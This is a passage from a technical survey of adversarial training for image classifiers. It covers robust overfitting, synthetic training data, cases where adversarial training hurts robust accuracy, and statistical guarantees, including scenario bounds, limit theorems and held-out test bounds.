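Cevher and co-authors blame the surrogate loss, and BETA's stable results support this explanation. But the surrogate loss can't be the only cause, because a similar effect appears in regression, where there is no classification error for the loss to mismatch. *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression* (Zhang and Li, 2023) studies small attacks on kernel regression, which approximates the training of very wide networks. Adversarial training could give a larger error on new inputs and a steeper function than ordinary training, but it did better on both measures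 when suitably regularised.

This may be because, in their formulas, a function fitted with very little regularisation passes through the training points and is flat at each one, so it has to climb more steeply in between. If the true function is $f(x)=x$ and the training points are (0, 0) and (1, 1), a straight line fits perfectly with a slope of 1. The cubic $3x^2-2x^3$ also fits both points and is flat at each, but its slope reaches 1.5 halfway and it differs from the true function almost everywhere between them.

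### Extra and generated images

Extra data helped more than any other remedy. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier and stopped training early, the smaller network's accuracy under attack rose to 59.8%. This fits the prediction that unlabelled data can make up for a shortage of labelled examples.

Later work replaced the extra photographs with artificial ones. Sven Gowal and colleagues showed in 2021 that a generative model can help even if it is trained only on the original training set. Cevher and co-authors list AutoAttack accuracies of 63.4% for one of Gowal's networks and 67.3% for a 2023 network of the same design, which used images from a better generator. Much larger networks by the same two groups reached 66.1% and 70.7%. Since the generators were trained without new photographs, the original images must contain more information about robust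 classification than adversarial training extracts from them directly.

### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With very few examples, adversarial training can be worse than no defence. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, proved this for linear classifiers with fewer examples than dimensions. The first entry of each input is $a$ for one class and $-a$ for the other, and all other entries are standard Gaussian noise. The adversary may change only the first entry. Training finds the classifier with the largest worst-case margin, and its error under attack is

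$$\Phi\Big(-\frac{(a-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})(a-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})}{\gamma}\Big),\qquad\gamma\approx\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable.

Let $d=1{,}000$, $n=50$, $a=6$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}=4$, so that $\gamma$ is about 4.5. The error under attack is about 0.4% after ordinary training, but about 19% after training against the same attack used in the test. The training attack shrinks the useful entry from 6 to 2, and with so few examples the noise entries also separate the training set by chance. The classifier therefore shifts weight from the useful entry to the noise entries.

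The theorem also covers attacks with a small limit on the sum of absolute changes, but not the usual per-pixel limit. Clarysse and colleagues looked for the same effect in networks, using attacks that hide the object itself:

- On photographs of birds, the adversary could brighten or darken the bird. Adversarial training increased errors under attack with fewer than 200 training images and reduced them with more.
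- When the adversary could blur the bird as if it were moving, adversarial training did harm with 20 images and helped with 50.
- On CIFAR-10, the adversary could black out a square of 2 × 2 pixels. Adversarial training again did harm on small subsets and helped on large ones.

These results don't depend on the quality of a test attack, because the perturbation sets are small enough to search completely. A 2 × 2 square fits into a CIFAR-10 image in only 961 places, and the test covered all of them. Early stopping didn't remove the problem, and stronger attacks during training made it worse.

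### Scenario bounds

Robust optimisation deals with unseen data through the scenario approach. This method replaces an unknown uncertainty set with $M$ random samples, called scenarios, and finds a solution that satisfies all of them. It then finds the smallest number $k$ of those scenarios that would have produced the same solution. A small $k$ suggests that a new scenario is unlikely to rule the solution out.

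Peng, Chen and Johansson (2025), in *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex–Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, extended this to stationary points of min-max problems that are neither convex nor concave. To a good approximation, their bound $v$ on the probability that a new scenario excludes the point solves

$$v\binom Mk v^k(1-v)^{M-k}=\frac{\beta}{M},$$

where $\beta$ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. With 1,000 scenarios and $\beta$ of one in a million, $v$ is 3.9% if ten scenarios determine the solution and 59% if 500 do. If all of them do, the bound is 100%.

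The theorem doesn't directly cover adversarial training, because its scenarios restrict the choices open to the two sides, whereas training images change the loss. We could turn each image into a restriction by allowing only parameters with a low worst-case loss on it, but the theorem needs convex sets of choices, and the set of such parameters generally isn't convex for a network. The payoff also has to be continuously differentiable, which rules out ReLUs. Peng and colleagues give a looser bound for non-convex sets, but it applies to global solutions. Even a version without these conditions would guarantee little for a network whose parameters depend on most of its training images, because $k$ would be close to $M$.

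### Sample guarantees and limit theorems from 2026

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, come closer to adversarial training as people practise it. Their result covers the usual norm ball, softer versions that let a perturbation leave the ball at a price, and a variant that gives difficult examples more weight. For the first two, the lowest worst-case loss on the sample exceeds the lowest expected worst-case loss by $2D_n+t$ or more with a probability of at most

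$$e^{-2nt^2/\beta^2},$$

and the same holds in the other direction. Here $\beta$ is the largest possible loss, and $D_n$ measures the complexity of the family of models. The loss has to be bounded, and its slope in the input must have a common limit for all models. A ReLU network meets these conditions if its inputs and weights are bounded.

With 50,000 images and $\beta=10$, the probability falls to 1% at $t=0.07$, which would be useful if $D_n$ were small. But standard estimates of terms like $D_n$ grow roughly like $\beta\sqrt{p/n}$ for $p$ parameters. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so the estimate is about 15 times the largest possible loss. The companion theorem about the trained model also assumes a nearly optimal solution on the sample, which adversarial training can't guarantee.

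*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) proves two central limit theorems, which describe how the lowest worst-case risk varies from sample to sample. In the first, for a large sample size $n$, this risk varies around its average like a normal variable with a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. That average may differ from the risk in the whole population. The second theorem removes this bias, but only after random noise is added to the data. Both require a dual problem to have a unique solution, which Kim and Kwon could establish for two classes under further conditions.

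The learner in Kim and Kwon's model may choose any measurable classifier, so the theorems describe the best possible defence rather than a network. They also exclude an adversary limited to a fixed ball, because the risk can then jump when the data change slightly. Suppose three classes sit at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with a third of the data, and the adversary may change each point's coordinates by a total of at most 1. The adversary can move all three classes to the origin, so even the best classifier is wrong two thirds of the time. If the third class sits even slightly farther left, the adversary can no longer make it overlap with the others, and the risk drops to one third. Kim and Kwon therefore use a smooth penalty on distance, much as Sinha and colleagues did.

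They also bound how much worse a classifier learned from $n$ examples can do than the best classifier. In three or more dimensions, the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 images, that factor is 0.996, and halving it would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images. If the images vary in only about 30 dimensions, a second bound shrinks like $n^{-1/30}$, and halving that factor would take about a billion times as many images.

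### What a held-out test set can guarantee

None of these complexity terms is necessary for a single trained network. If nobody used the 10,000 test images to choose the network or its settings, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in any measured share to 1.2 percentage points with 95% confidence. The CIFAR-10 network that α,β-CROWN certified on 66.0% of test images would then be certifiable on at least 64.8% of new images from the same source. The bound does not apply if the network was tuned on the test images, a practice Kaulen and colleagues found to be common. The same bound holds for accuracy under attack, but only for the particular attack tested.
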